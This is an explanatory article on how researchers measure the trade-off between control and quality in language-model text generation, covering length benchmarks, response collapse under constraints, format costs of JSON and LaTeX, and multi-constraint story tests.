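Suppose half of the prompts in a test are easy and half are hard. Model V complies only on the easy prompts, with a quality of 0.8. Model W complies on every prompt, with a quality of 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.6 on the hard ones. The average quality of compliant responses is 0.8 for Model V and 0.75 for Model W, even though Model W beats Model V on the easy prompts and is the only one to comply on the hard ones.

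Comparing the models only on prompts where both comply gives 0.8 for Model V and 0.9 for Model W, which corrects the order. This works for two models, but the set of shared prompts shrinks with every model added, and the remaining prompts tend to be the easiest. Multiplying quality among compliant responses by the share that comply avoids this problem and gives 0.4 for Model V and 0.75 for Model W. The result equals the average of compliance times quality over all responses.

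### The pair of scores for each task

The scores in these formulas vary with the task. The last column of the table lists failures that one of the two scores would miss.

| Task | Usual control score | Usual quality score | Failure that one score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Share of texts a classifier labels as requested | Fluency and diversity | Repeated stock phrases of praise |
| Keywords | Share of required words that appear | Fluency | A bare list of the words |
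| Length | Distance from the requested length | Judge's rating, ignoring length | Padding, or a good text that stops early |
| Story with many constraints | Share of constraints met | Coherence | Constraints copied in without transitions |
| Steered concept | Judge's rating of the concept | Judge's ratings of relevance and fluency | A text about the concept that ignores the request |

When a system must include given keywords, the definition of success can change how it compares with others. In tests by Lorandi and Belz, BOLT included at least one of the four required words in 99% of its texts but all four in only 26.7%. C BART included all four every time, but it was less fluent, with a SLOR score of 9.7 against 13.2 for Llama 2 70B prompted without examples. Llama 2 included all four words in 27.6% of its texts. An advertiser who must name four products would choose C BART and edit the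 text, while someone happy with one or two of the words would choose Llama 2.

In story generation, either score is easy to raise alone. Atmakuru and colleagues point out that a model could raise its quality score by reproducing the best story it has memorized, regardless of the prompt, or raise its controllability score by pasting the required plot points together.

### Length and quality in long texts

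Length is the condition for which researchers have developed paired scores furthest. *LongWriter* introduced LongBench-Write, a set of 120 writing requests in English and Chinese, each with a word count. For a requested length $l$ and an actual length $l'$, the length score is

$$S_l=\begin{cases}100\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\dfrac{l'/l-1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l'>l\\[2ex] 100\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\dfrac{l/l'-1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l'\le l\end{cases}$$

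If a user asks for 5,000 words, a 10,000-word text scores 67 and a 2,500-word text scores 50. The score reaches zero at four times the requested length or a third of it. The formula penalizes short texts more heavily because the researchers considered them a worse failure. That makes sense for a commissioned report but not for a form with a word limit.

GPT-4o rated quality on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. The overall score is the mean of length and quality. These results are for models from 2024:

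| Model | Length, all requests | Quality, all requests | Overall | Length, over 4,000 words | Quality, over 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 91.8 | 78.6 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 87.7 | 80.7 | 26.0 | 80.9 |
| LongWriter-9B-DPO | 82.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 81.6 |

LongWriter-9B-DPO, a small model that the researchers trained to write long texts, ranks first overall despite having the lowest quality score of the three. GPT-4o's quality scores may be inflated because it judged its own writing. In the researchers' own comparison, people picked the better of two whole outputs, and LongWriter-9B-DPO tied with GPT-4o.

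On requests for more than 4,000 words, GPT-4o almost completely failed to reach the requested length. The mean of its two scores is still 45.5, while their product, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 4.8. A reader who wants a 10,000-word article would find the product less misleading, but someone who would settle for a good short article might prefer the mean.

Later work has kept the separate scores but changed the details. *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (*Self-Lengthen*, 2024) distinguishes requests for an approximate length, a range, a minimum and a maximum. *LARFT* (2026) reports both the share of responses within an acceptable distance of the target and the average relative distance. It also uses LongBench-Write, but with DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o as the judge of quality.

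*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses yet another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and apparently another formula. One row of its LongBench-Write results has 98.4 for quality, 84.7 for length and 83.3 overall, which matches the product of the two scores (0.984 × 0.847) rather than their mean, 91.6. Readers therefore can't compare overall scores from these papers, even though the benchmark has the same name.

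For their own tests on stories, Rajendhran and colleagues state the product openly. With $r$ for the actual length divided by the requested length, they compute

$$\text{length-adjusted quality}=\text{quality}\times\min\left(r,\ \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

A story with a quality score of 80 that is half as long as requested gets an adjusted score of 40. Under *LongWriter*'s rule, it would get a length score of 50 and an overall score of 65. The adjustment lowers the scores of models such as Gemma 4 31B, which maintained its quality on longer requests only by falling further short of the requested length.

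A quality score can also favour short texts directly. The rubric in *POLARIS* subtracts points for ten kinds of flaw, including clichés and stilted dialogue, and a short story has fewer sentences where these flaws can appear. Rajendhran and colleagues noticed that short outputs could get inflated scores for this reason.

### Stopping early and padding

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, report an extreme case of texts rated highly for quality despite being far too short. They asked models for a story in 100 sections, totalling about 20,000 words, and ran each prompt five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote two sections and 176 words on average. An LLM judge gave its stories 88.7% for quality, slightly above the 86.7% for GPT-4o mini, which wrote 959 words.

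Their length accuracy compares the average length of the five runs, $\mu$, with the target $L$:

$$\text{accuracy}=100\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|\mu-L|}{L}\right)$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.9% and GPT-4o mini scored 4.8%. Averaging before scoring causes the same problem here as in joint scores, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that alternated between 50% and 150% of the target length would score 100%. He, Yang and colleagues therefore also report volatility, the standard deviation of the length divided by its average.

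Low volatility can also be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped at nearly the same point every time, so its volatility was only 1.9%, against 33.9% for GPT-4o mini. This is called "pseudo-stability". Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better here on both judged quality and volatility, and the failure appears only in the length score.

The opposite failure is padding. In *LongWeave* (2025), smaller open models tended to write longer texts than other models but scored lower overall. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) warn that a model rewarded for length can earn the reward by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so they added a separate check for repetition.

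Wu and colleagues score length, writing and format separately. A plain average would let the score with the largest numerical range dominate, so they rescale each score within a group of candidate texts before averaging. However, rescaling can magnify trivial differences. If every candidate is within a few words of the right length, rescaling makes those few words count as much as a real difference in writing.

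### Comparing systems at the same level of control

Many methods of control have a strength setting, and more strength usually means more control and lower quality. Comparing two methods at one setting each may only show that their designers chose different strengths. In this invented example, each cell gives control first and then quality:

| Strength | Method F | Method G |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.8 |
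| Medium | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| High | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 |

At medium strength, Method F has better quality and Method G has better control, so we can't tell which is better overall without comparing their quality at the same level of control. Method G reaches a control of 0.7 with a quality of 0.7. Method F has no setting that gives a control of 0.7, but using medium strength for half of the prompts and high strength for the other half gives an average control of 0.7 and an average quality of 0.65, so Method G is better at that level. At a control of 0.5, the same calculation gives Method F a quality of 0.85, compared with 0.8 for Method G, so Method F is better there.

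The two methods' curves of quality against control cross. One method dominates another if its quality is at least equal at every level of control and higher at some level. The dominant method is the better choice for every user who cares only about these two scores, so no joint score is needed. Method G would dominate if its quality were 0.1 higher at low and medium strength. Because the curves cross, the choice depends on how much control the user needs.

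Yang and colleagues draw curves of this kind for steering methods, but plot a combined measure of side effects instead of quality. An ordinary prompt has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point. A steering method beats that point only if one of its settings gives more control or fewer side effects and is no worse on the other measure.

For the study's other tests, they use one strength setting per method, the one with the highest harmonic mean. The formula is therefore part of the method, since a product or a different weighting might lead to a different choice. They also choose the setting on the same prompts they use for evaluation, which they acknowledge makes the results somewhat optimistic. Choosing it on separate prompts would remove this bias.

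When the condition is length, researchers can match systems by giving them all the same limit. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had twenty models write military planning briefs from long packets of documents. A judge checked the content of each brief, but not its prose style, against a list of expert requirements. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.70 without a limit and 0.26 with a limit of 3,000 words, which the models were told about and the researchers enforced before grading.

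When the researchers cut the texts to a shared length limit, the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.95), so the better models had not scored higher merely by writing more. Texts below the limit can still differ in length, and a model that plans badly may lose its ending in the cut.

The other approach is to let lengths vary and correct for them statistically. Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares pairs of answers, has an option for this. In simplified form, it estimates

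$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\,(\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of each model and $\gamma$ is the advantage the judge gives to length. Ranking models by $\beta$ then estimates which would win if their answers were equally long.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this correction to compare two trained versions of Qwen3-4B. One was rewarded for quality alone and wrote much longer answers, while the other also had its answer length controlled. After the correction, the length-controlled version scored 17.3 against 16.6 on hard prompts and 48.3 against 46.2 on creative writing. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so neither version is clearly better.

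The correction treats padding and useful detail the same way, so if longer answers win because they explain more, it removes part of a real difference in quality. A shared length limit tests what each model can do with the same space, so it is the better choice when users set a limit.

### A level playing field

Comparisons also go wrong when each system has its own prompts and classifier, as was normal in older work on controlled generation. Lorandi and Belz tried to remove these differences. In September 2023, they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing. Of 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, only 10 came with usable code and models. After dropping two systems whose topics didn't fit, they added two well-known baselines and two prompted language models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, for a total of 12 systems.

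Every system wrote from the same four sets of opening texts wherever its running time allowed, three times with different random seeds. The sets contained 35, 5,000, 1,571 and 625 items. Sentiment and topic each had three classifiers, and the control score was the average share of texts they accepted. Simple word matching scored the keywords. The researchers measured fluency with SLOR from two language models and diversity with distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3. For sentiment, some of the results were:

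| System | Control | SLOR | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 12.0 | 38.8% |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 11.5 | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples | 90.7% | 12.9 | 32.3% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | 13.2 | 43.0% |
| DExperts | 50.4% | 11.9 | 56.1% |

Prior CTG dominates both GeDi and DExperts on control and fluency. When diversity is also counted, no system in the study dominates DExperts, even though its control is no better than chance. The more measures a study has, the easier it is for a system to be best on some combination of them. Lorandi and Belz warn that reporting many measures can make systems harder to compare.

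The choice of classifier changed the ranking too. Two classifiers accepted 95.0% and 97.6% of GeDi's texts, but the third accepted only 81.0%. Averaging the three rates puts GeDi behind Prior CTG, while using the majority classification for each text puts it first, with 97.4% against 92.4%.

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their control scores with the original publications on the same set of opening texts:

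| System | Attribute | Originally published | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose. BOLT went from slightly ahead of PPLM (Dathathri et al.) to 17 points behind it. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.31 and not statistically significant, although eight pairs are too few to estimate it well.

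The shared evaluation used different classifiers and newly generated texts. Either change could explain these gaps, so they don't show that the original researchers exaggerated. Scoring the original texts with the new classifiers would separate the two effects. The DExperts result needs particular caution because 50.5% is what a system would score with its control switched off. Multi CTG's results were also exactly at chance. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's code as a black box, so a setup fault could explain both systems' results.

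The topic comparison wasn't quite fair either. The shared list had four topics, but PPLM and CAT-PAW supported only science and technology, on which all the systems did best. Their topic scores therefore seem to reflect only the easiest part of the test, as does PPLM's 86.6% for topic in the combined task.

The study also ran each system at its default settings, so it compares one point per system instead of a curve. For the prompted models, the prompt is one of these settings, and adding two examples to Falcon's prompt lowered its control of sentiment from 79.8% to 65.8%. Running time for sentiment ranged from 0.19 seconds per text for DExperts to 37 seconds for PPLM, so a user who needs many texts might rule out PPLM regardless of its scores.

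Most of the systems build on GPT-2 or models of similar age, and the two prompted models date from 2023. The finding that specialised systems controlled text better than prompted models is therefore a historical result. The evidence about evaluation still applies to current models, since using a new classifier or combining three classifiers differently can still reorder systems with close scores.

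## What happens to the text when constraints are added to a prompt

A constraint that has nothing to do with length can make a response much shorter. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, to explain how vaccines protect against disease, and it wrote 402 words with seven numbered steps. When they banned the word "the", it wrote a single 55-word paragraph. They call this "response collapse". Their April 2026 study measures how much content models lose this way and examines whether the loss is avoidable.

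### Forty requests and eight bans

The 40 requests call for long, informative answers. Ten ask for explanations, ten for advice, ten for comparisons and ten for technical descriptions. Each of the eight constraints is a short instruction at the end of the prompt. Six ban one thing each: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or a set of five linking words such as "however". The other two ban commas together with colons, and commas together with lists.

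Seven instruction-tuned models answered the requests with and without each constraint. GPT-4o then compared the two answers side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness (how thoroughly it covers the topic). This gave 320 comparisons per model.

| Model | Released | Change in comprehensiveness | Comparisons won by the unconstrained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2024 | −17.4% | 78.1% |
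| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2025 | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | −48.1% | 99.7% |

For Qwen 2.5, the average rating fell from 8.97 to 4.66. The paper's headline range of 14% to 48% combines results from two judges, since the 14% is Mistral's loss in GPT-4o mini's ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different company, ranked the three models it judged in the same order, with losses of 18% to 49%.

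Banning commas caused some of the largest losses, lowering Qwen 2.5's rating by 71%. Banning lists lowered ratings the least, by only 3% for Mistral. Banning the word "the" lowered the ratings of the three main models (Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) by between 20% and 51%, even though the word has no role in formatting. Ratings also fell on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions, except for Llama 3.1 on mathematics, where its answers were already short.

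Larger size didn't prevent quality loss in the Llama models, but the 70B model is also a later version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Most of these models were old or small by the time the study appeared, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current frontier models, though some of those also lose quality on IFBench.

### Responses that broke the ban

The study reports constraint satisfaction for only two of the seven models. Llama 3.1 averaged 93.7% and Qwen 2.5 averaged 95.6%, with most individual rates above 90%. The main exception was the colon ban, which Llama satisfied 65.8% of the time because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

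Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the loss occurs in responses that follow the constraint. But they don't report removing responses that broke it, and their 320 comparisons equal 40 requests times eight constraints, which suggests that they kept them all. Removing the failures would probably change little. Under the comma ban, 99% of Llama's responses and 98% of Qwen's complied, and both models still lost heavily. A response that ignores a ban can be as long as it would have been without one, so including failures is more likely to hide part of the loss than to create it.

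### Whether judges merely prefer long answers

LLM judges often favour longer responses, and the comma ban cut Llama's average response from 685 tokens to 297. The ratings could therefore reflect this preference for length rather than a loss of content.

To check this, the researchers used eight of the requests and three models, and counted how many factual claims from the unconstrained answer also appeared in the constrained one. On average, the constrained answers kept 49.8% of the claims and were 49.0% as long. If the models had only cut padding, the answers should have kept more of the claims.

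The 49.8% figure probably overstates the loss, because two unconstrained answers to the same question would also differ in their claims, and the study doesn't report by how much. Mistral's answers under the list ban were 5% longer than the originals, and GPT-4o rated them almost as comprehensive, but they contained only 59% of the original claims, so they presumably made other points instead. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, however, interpret the list results as evidence that answers lose content even when they don't get shorter.

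If two unconstrained answers to the same prompt share about 60% of their claims, Llama's comma-free answers lost little, since they kept 55%. Qwen's kept 34%, which is a large loss even against a 60% baseline. The actual baseline would be easy to measure by comparing pairs of unconstrained answers.

The second check was a human evaluation. Ten people with graduate-level education in science or technology rated 960 pairs of answers from the three models. They didn't know which answer was constrained or what the constraints were.

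| Criterion | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key ideas | −14.3% | −22.5% | −41.4% |
| Comprehensiveness | −17.4% | −27.0% | −46.9% |
| Helpfulness | −17.1% | −27.4% | −43.7% |
| Correctness | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
| Conciseness | −5.5% | −14.7% | −27.3% |
| Readability | −8.5% | −15.1% | −31.5% |

The paper treats the first four criteria as information and the last two as surface, and reports that information scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as surface scores. Its information averages match the table only if correctness is left out. With correctness included, the ratios are about 1.3 to 2.0, so information scores still fell more, but by a smaller margin.

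Even conciseness ratings fell, although the constrained answers were much shorter. Raters had instructions not to count a short answer with little in it as concise, which may explain the drop. A halo effect could also explain it.

A preference for length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, especially for Qwen. But the study doesn't compare answers of equal length, so it can't separate the value of the missing content from the judges' preference for longer text. The loss also matters only to readers who want depth. Someone who wanted a quick answer about vaccines might prefer the 55-word version.

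### Rewriting a free draft

The two-pass test, in which the model rewrites its own unconstrained answer to meet the constraint, provides the best evidence that the loss is avoidable. It covered ten requests and two constraints. The table shows how much of the unconstrained answer's length each method kept.

| Model | No commas, one pass | No commas, two passes | No "the", one pass | No "the", two passes |
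|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 100% | 46% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 86% | 57% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 40% | 16% | 79% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the collapse a planning failure, meaning that the model can write the longer answer but doesn't plan to. Qwen recovers only partly without commas, which suggests that it also has difficulty writing such text.

The test measures length but not quality. In the vaccine example, the rewrite has 323 words and keeps all seven steps, but it contains ungrammatical phrases such as "prompting immune system to identify", so some of the loss of fluency remains. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the one-pass prompt lacked. Adding it there might have recovered some of the length without a draft.

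The main results contain further evidence of avoidable cost. Any text that obeys the ban on both commas and lists also obeys the ban on commas alone, so the best text under the stricter rule can't be better than the best under the looser one. Yet the models did better under the stricter rule:

| Model | Rating with commas banned | Rating with commas and lists banned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.42 | 7.38 |
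| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.17 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.20 | 6.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.60 | 4.40 |

At least some of the loss under the comma ban was therefore avoidable, if most of these answers complied. The likely reason is that the list ban also included an instruction to write in prose paragraphs, so the model was told what to write as well as what to leave out.

The researchers also asked whether long answers without the banned item are too improbable for the model to write. They measured the perplexity of the rewrites with each model's base version. It was 1.15 times that of the free answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, so such text is not very improbable for these two models. For Qwen it was 2.54 times. Qwen's collapsed answers had a slightly higher perplexity than its rewrites (5.6 against 5.1), which the researchers take as strong evidence that the model wasn't drifting towards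 more probable text. But longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, so a gap this small is weak evidence.

### Predicting length before writing starts

If the model settles on a short answer in advance, its internal activations should reveal this before it writes anything. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of 120 prompts, which were the 40 requests with no constraint, with the comma ban and with the "the" ban. They then fitted a linear formula (a probe) to predict the length of the answer, and tested it on prompts left out of the fitting. With $\ell_i$ for the actual lengths, $\hat\ell_i$ for the predictions and $\bar\ell$ for the average length, the score is

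$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i)^2}{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best score was 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen 2.5. Among five models, those that lost more comprehensiveness tended to have more predictable lengths.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the probe may only detect whether the prompt contains a ban. Suppose Qwen's answers average 450 words with no constraint, 40 when commas are banned and 70 when "the" is banned, which is close to its real lengths, and that lengths within each group have a standard deviation of 60 words. A predictor given only the ban in the prompt, if any, would score 0.91. It would also score higher for models whose answers shrink more, which is the pattern the study found. Testing the probe separately within each group would show whether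 the activations contain information beyond the presence of the ban.

The probe can predict much of the variation in length from the activations before the model starts writing, but this doesn't show that the information it uses causes the short answers. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the length changed.

### Base models

The researchers gave the same prompts to the base versions of three of the models. Comprehensiveness fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen. The unconstrained answer won 55%, 59% and 45% of the comparisons respectively, not far from chance. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility by teaching models a narrow set of answer templates that depend on common words and punctuation.

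The contrast is large for Qwen, which gained 7% before tuning and lost 48% after it. It is smaller for Mistral, which lost 11% before tuning and 17% after it. When "the" was banned, the base version of Mistral lost 24%, slightly more than the 20% the tuned version lost.

Another, simpler explanation for the small effects is that base models often don't follow instructions, and a ban won't shorten a model's answers if the model ignores it. The study doesn't report how often the base models met the constraints, so we can't tell whether they did so without losing content or kept using commas. Their unconstrained answers were also worse to begin with, at about 6 out of 10 against 8 or 9, so their scores had less room to fall.

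The probes on two base models had negative scores, meaning they did worse than guessing the average. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take this to mean that base models have no such internal signal. But these probes used only 30 samples, with several thousand activation values per prompt, and a probe can easily fail under those conditions even if a signal exists.

### Rating answers alone or side by side

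The measured loss depended heavily on the evaluation method. For Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge in both cases, the average drop was 3.5% under independent scoring and 23.4% under pairwise comparison.

| Constraint | Independent scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | −5.4% | −27.0% |
| No "the" | −2.8% | −22.6% |
| No linking words | −0.5% | −19.1% |
| No lists | 0.0% | −12.9% |
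| Average of all eight | −3.5% | −23.4% |

A judge that sees a short answer alone may not detect what is missing, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the two judges also had different instructions. The independent judge rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was instructed to ignore formatting. A short answer can be as clear as a long one, so including clarity in the average reduces the measured loss in quality. The pairwise judge rated comprehensiveness and usefulness, and was instructed to use the full scale and to give credit for "structured explanation", which is harder to provide when lists are banned.

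Pairwise ratings can also exaggerate differences. The unconstrained answers averaged 8.54 when rated alone and 9.22 when rated next to a weaker answer. The human ratings don't show which average is more accurate, because the human raters also saw the answers in pairs. A fairer test would use the same criteria and wording for both methods. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that independent scoring can miss a loss that nearly every direct comparison detects, and that the sixfold difference in size is uncertain.

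### Instructions companies really use

Few users ban commas, so the researchers also tried four instructions that a business might put in its prompts. GPT-4o again compared the resulting answers with unconstrained ones.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Skip openers such as "Certainly!" | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Use hedging such as "may" or "might" | −26.4% | −26.8% |
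| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

When told to skip the opener, Qwen cut its answers from 448 words to 113. It may have treated the instruction to "start directly" as a request for brevity, in which case the answers shrank because it misinterpreted the instruction rather than because it lost a template. When the user asks for plain language, some loss of detail is part of the request, because a text without technical terms should leave out some technical detail.

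### Required formats

Software that uses a language model often needs the output in JSON, a format that puts each piece of information in a labelled field. A prompt can ask for JSON, or the software can enforce it by blocking every token that would break the format's grammar.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring formats such as JSON lowered scores on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 76% of school maths problems in ordinary text and 49% when it had to fill in specified JSON fields. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, it solved 75%. On another task, using the service's JSON mode, the model always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks, perhaps by keeping the model to the permitted answers. These results are for models available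 in 2024 and come from content-only evaluations, in which a correct answer gets full marks however badly the model explains it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) also measured writing quality. They had models write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and used GPT-5.2 to judge the text. To check that the judge wasn't reacting to the markup, they had it rate the text again without it.

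| Model | Quality in free text | Written in LaTeX, markup removed | Written freely, then converted, markup removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 51.5 | −10.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.7 | −7.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.7 | −4.0 | −0.5 |

Having the model write first and format afterwards recovered most of the loss, much as the two-pass test did for length. Letting the model reason privately before answering helped mainly on maths and science questions. It had mixed results on logic puzzles and did not close the gap on writing.

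On the reasoning tasks, Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format lowered open models' scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the grammar lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on school maths, where asking for JSON reduced scores little or not at all. Enforcing it reduced them by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. School maths is easier than most of the tasks Lee and colleagues used, which may be why the request alone did so little harm. Both studies included Qwen3 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

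The way researchers define the loss also affects its size. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, sets every gain to zero:

$$\text{tax}=\max(0,\ \text{accuracy without the format}-\text{accuracy with it})$$

If a format lowers accuracy by 5 points on one task and raises it by 5 on another, the average tax is 2.5 points, although average accuracy hasn't changed. The paper reports gains separately, but its taxes aren't comparable with the signed differences in other studies.

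Asking for JSON can also make answers less varied, which an accuracy score would not measure. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that answers became more predictable on average when the prompt asked for JSON. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. The change was small for models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose answers already had little variety without JSON.

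### The disagreement about closed models

Lee and colleagues found almost no loss on the reasoning tasks in three recent closed models, as long as the software didn't enforce a grammar. Averaged over tasks and formats, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report a 31% loss for GPT-4o mini, which they present as contradicting this finding.

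The two results don't really conflict, because one concerns the accuracy of answers in a required format and the other concerns the thoroughness of explanations under a word or punctuation ban. The two studies also tested different models. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the closed models that Tam and colleagues tested that year also lost accuracy under required formats. Neither study shows whether newer closed models keep their explanations thorough under a comma ban.

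*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard competition maths and found a large loss when it had to answer in JSON, which suggests that the choice of model explains much of the disagreement. The study also included a useful control, a prompt that asked for the same details as the JSON fields but in ordinary prose.

| Model | Ordinary step-by-step answer | Detailed prose | JSON |
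|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test but none in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Much of the loss occurred because it ran out of space before reaching the answer, and Fan's JSON also had many more fields to fill in. GPT-4o mini's loss persisted even with four times the space. Fan argues that formats do harm when a task is already near the limit of a model's ability. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.7's score on a harder competition fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, but the difference is only seven of 133 problems. Letting the models reason first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

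### Stories under 7 to 39 constraints

Researchers can add constraints to a story prompt gradually. In the 2024 CS4 study, Atmakuru and colleagues gave six 7-billion-parameter models a short story by GPT-4 and asked them to revise it to about 500 words while meeting 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. Most of the constraints concerned plot, characters or style. GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each revision met each constraint and rated the revision's coherence.

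Both scores fell as constraints were added, but at different rates. Going from 7 to 39 constraints lowered constraint satisfaction by about 35% for LLaMA-2 7B and 20% for Gemma 7B. Between 7 and 23 constraints, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent, but its constraint satisfaction fell by 25%, a decline that a test of coherence alone would have missed.

Training on human preferences helped mainly when there were few constraints. At 7 constraints, OLMo was much better with this training than without it, but the two versions were nearly equal at 31 and 39. At 39, the preference-trained version had a slightly higher joint score (the product of coherence and satisfaction), but its median story was 843 words, far over the limit. The extra length may explain the higher score.

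Some of the loss was probably unavoidable. A 500-word story with 39 constraints has about 13 words for each, and even a skilled writer might struggle to make it flow. Atmakuru and colleagues didn't ask people to write under the same conditions, so the study can't show how much better the models could have done.

### Constraints met in passing

A follow-up from the same group looks for constraints that a model has merely pasted into the text. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, again set 39 constraints and about 500 words. They checked the constraints once on the full text and again on a summary a quarter as long. Their reasoning is that a constraint which matters to the story should survive the summary, while one the model met in passing will drop out. These are results for stories, with coherence rated from 1 to 5:

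| Model | Constraints met | Still met in the summary | Coherence of the full story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 95.1% | 69.9% | 3.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.7% | 44.4% | 3.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.9% | 41.1% | 3.70 |
| LFM2 24B | 79.0% | 42.5% | 1.90 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 77.8% | 40.3% | 3.12 |

LFM2 and Gemma 3n met almost the same share of constraints, but LFM2's stories were far less coherent. LFM2's constraint satisfaction stayed high while its coherence fell, the opposite of LLaMA-2's pattern.

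The drop in the summary column partly reflects length, because a text of about 125 words has little room for 39 constraints. Sharma and colleagues also had two models write short articles directly. For news, GPT-5 Mini met 41.5% of the constraints in the short articles and 38.5% in the summaries of its full articles, so most of its drop came from the lack of space. For the older Llama 3 8B, the figures were 21.3% and 6.9%, and this larger gap is much stronger evidence that it met constraints only in passing. The summary test is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what share of constraints a model met superficially.

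### The same constraints, all at once or one by one

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) varied when models received the constraints. Six open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters wrote stories for 160 tasks. For each task, the model received the same requirements either all in one prompt or spread over five to nine turns, updating its story after each turn.

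When constraints were given gradually, the average share of constraints met fell from 85% to 74%, and coherence fell from 3.23 to 2.76 out of 5. Any loss inherent to the constraints is the same in both conditions, so the extra loss was avoidable. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models patched new requirements into an existing plot instead of replanning it.

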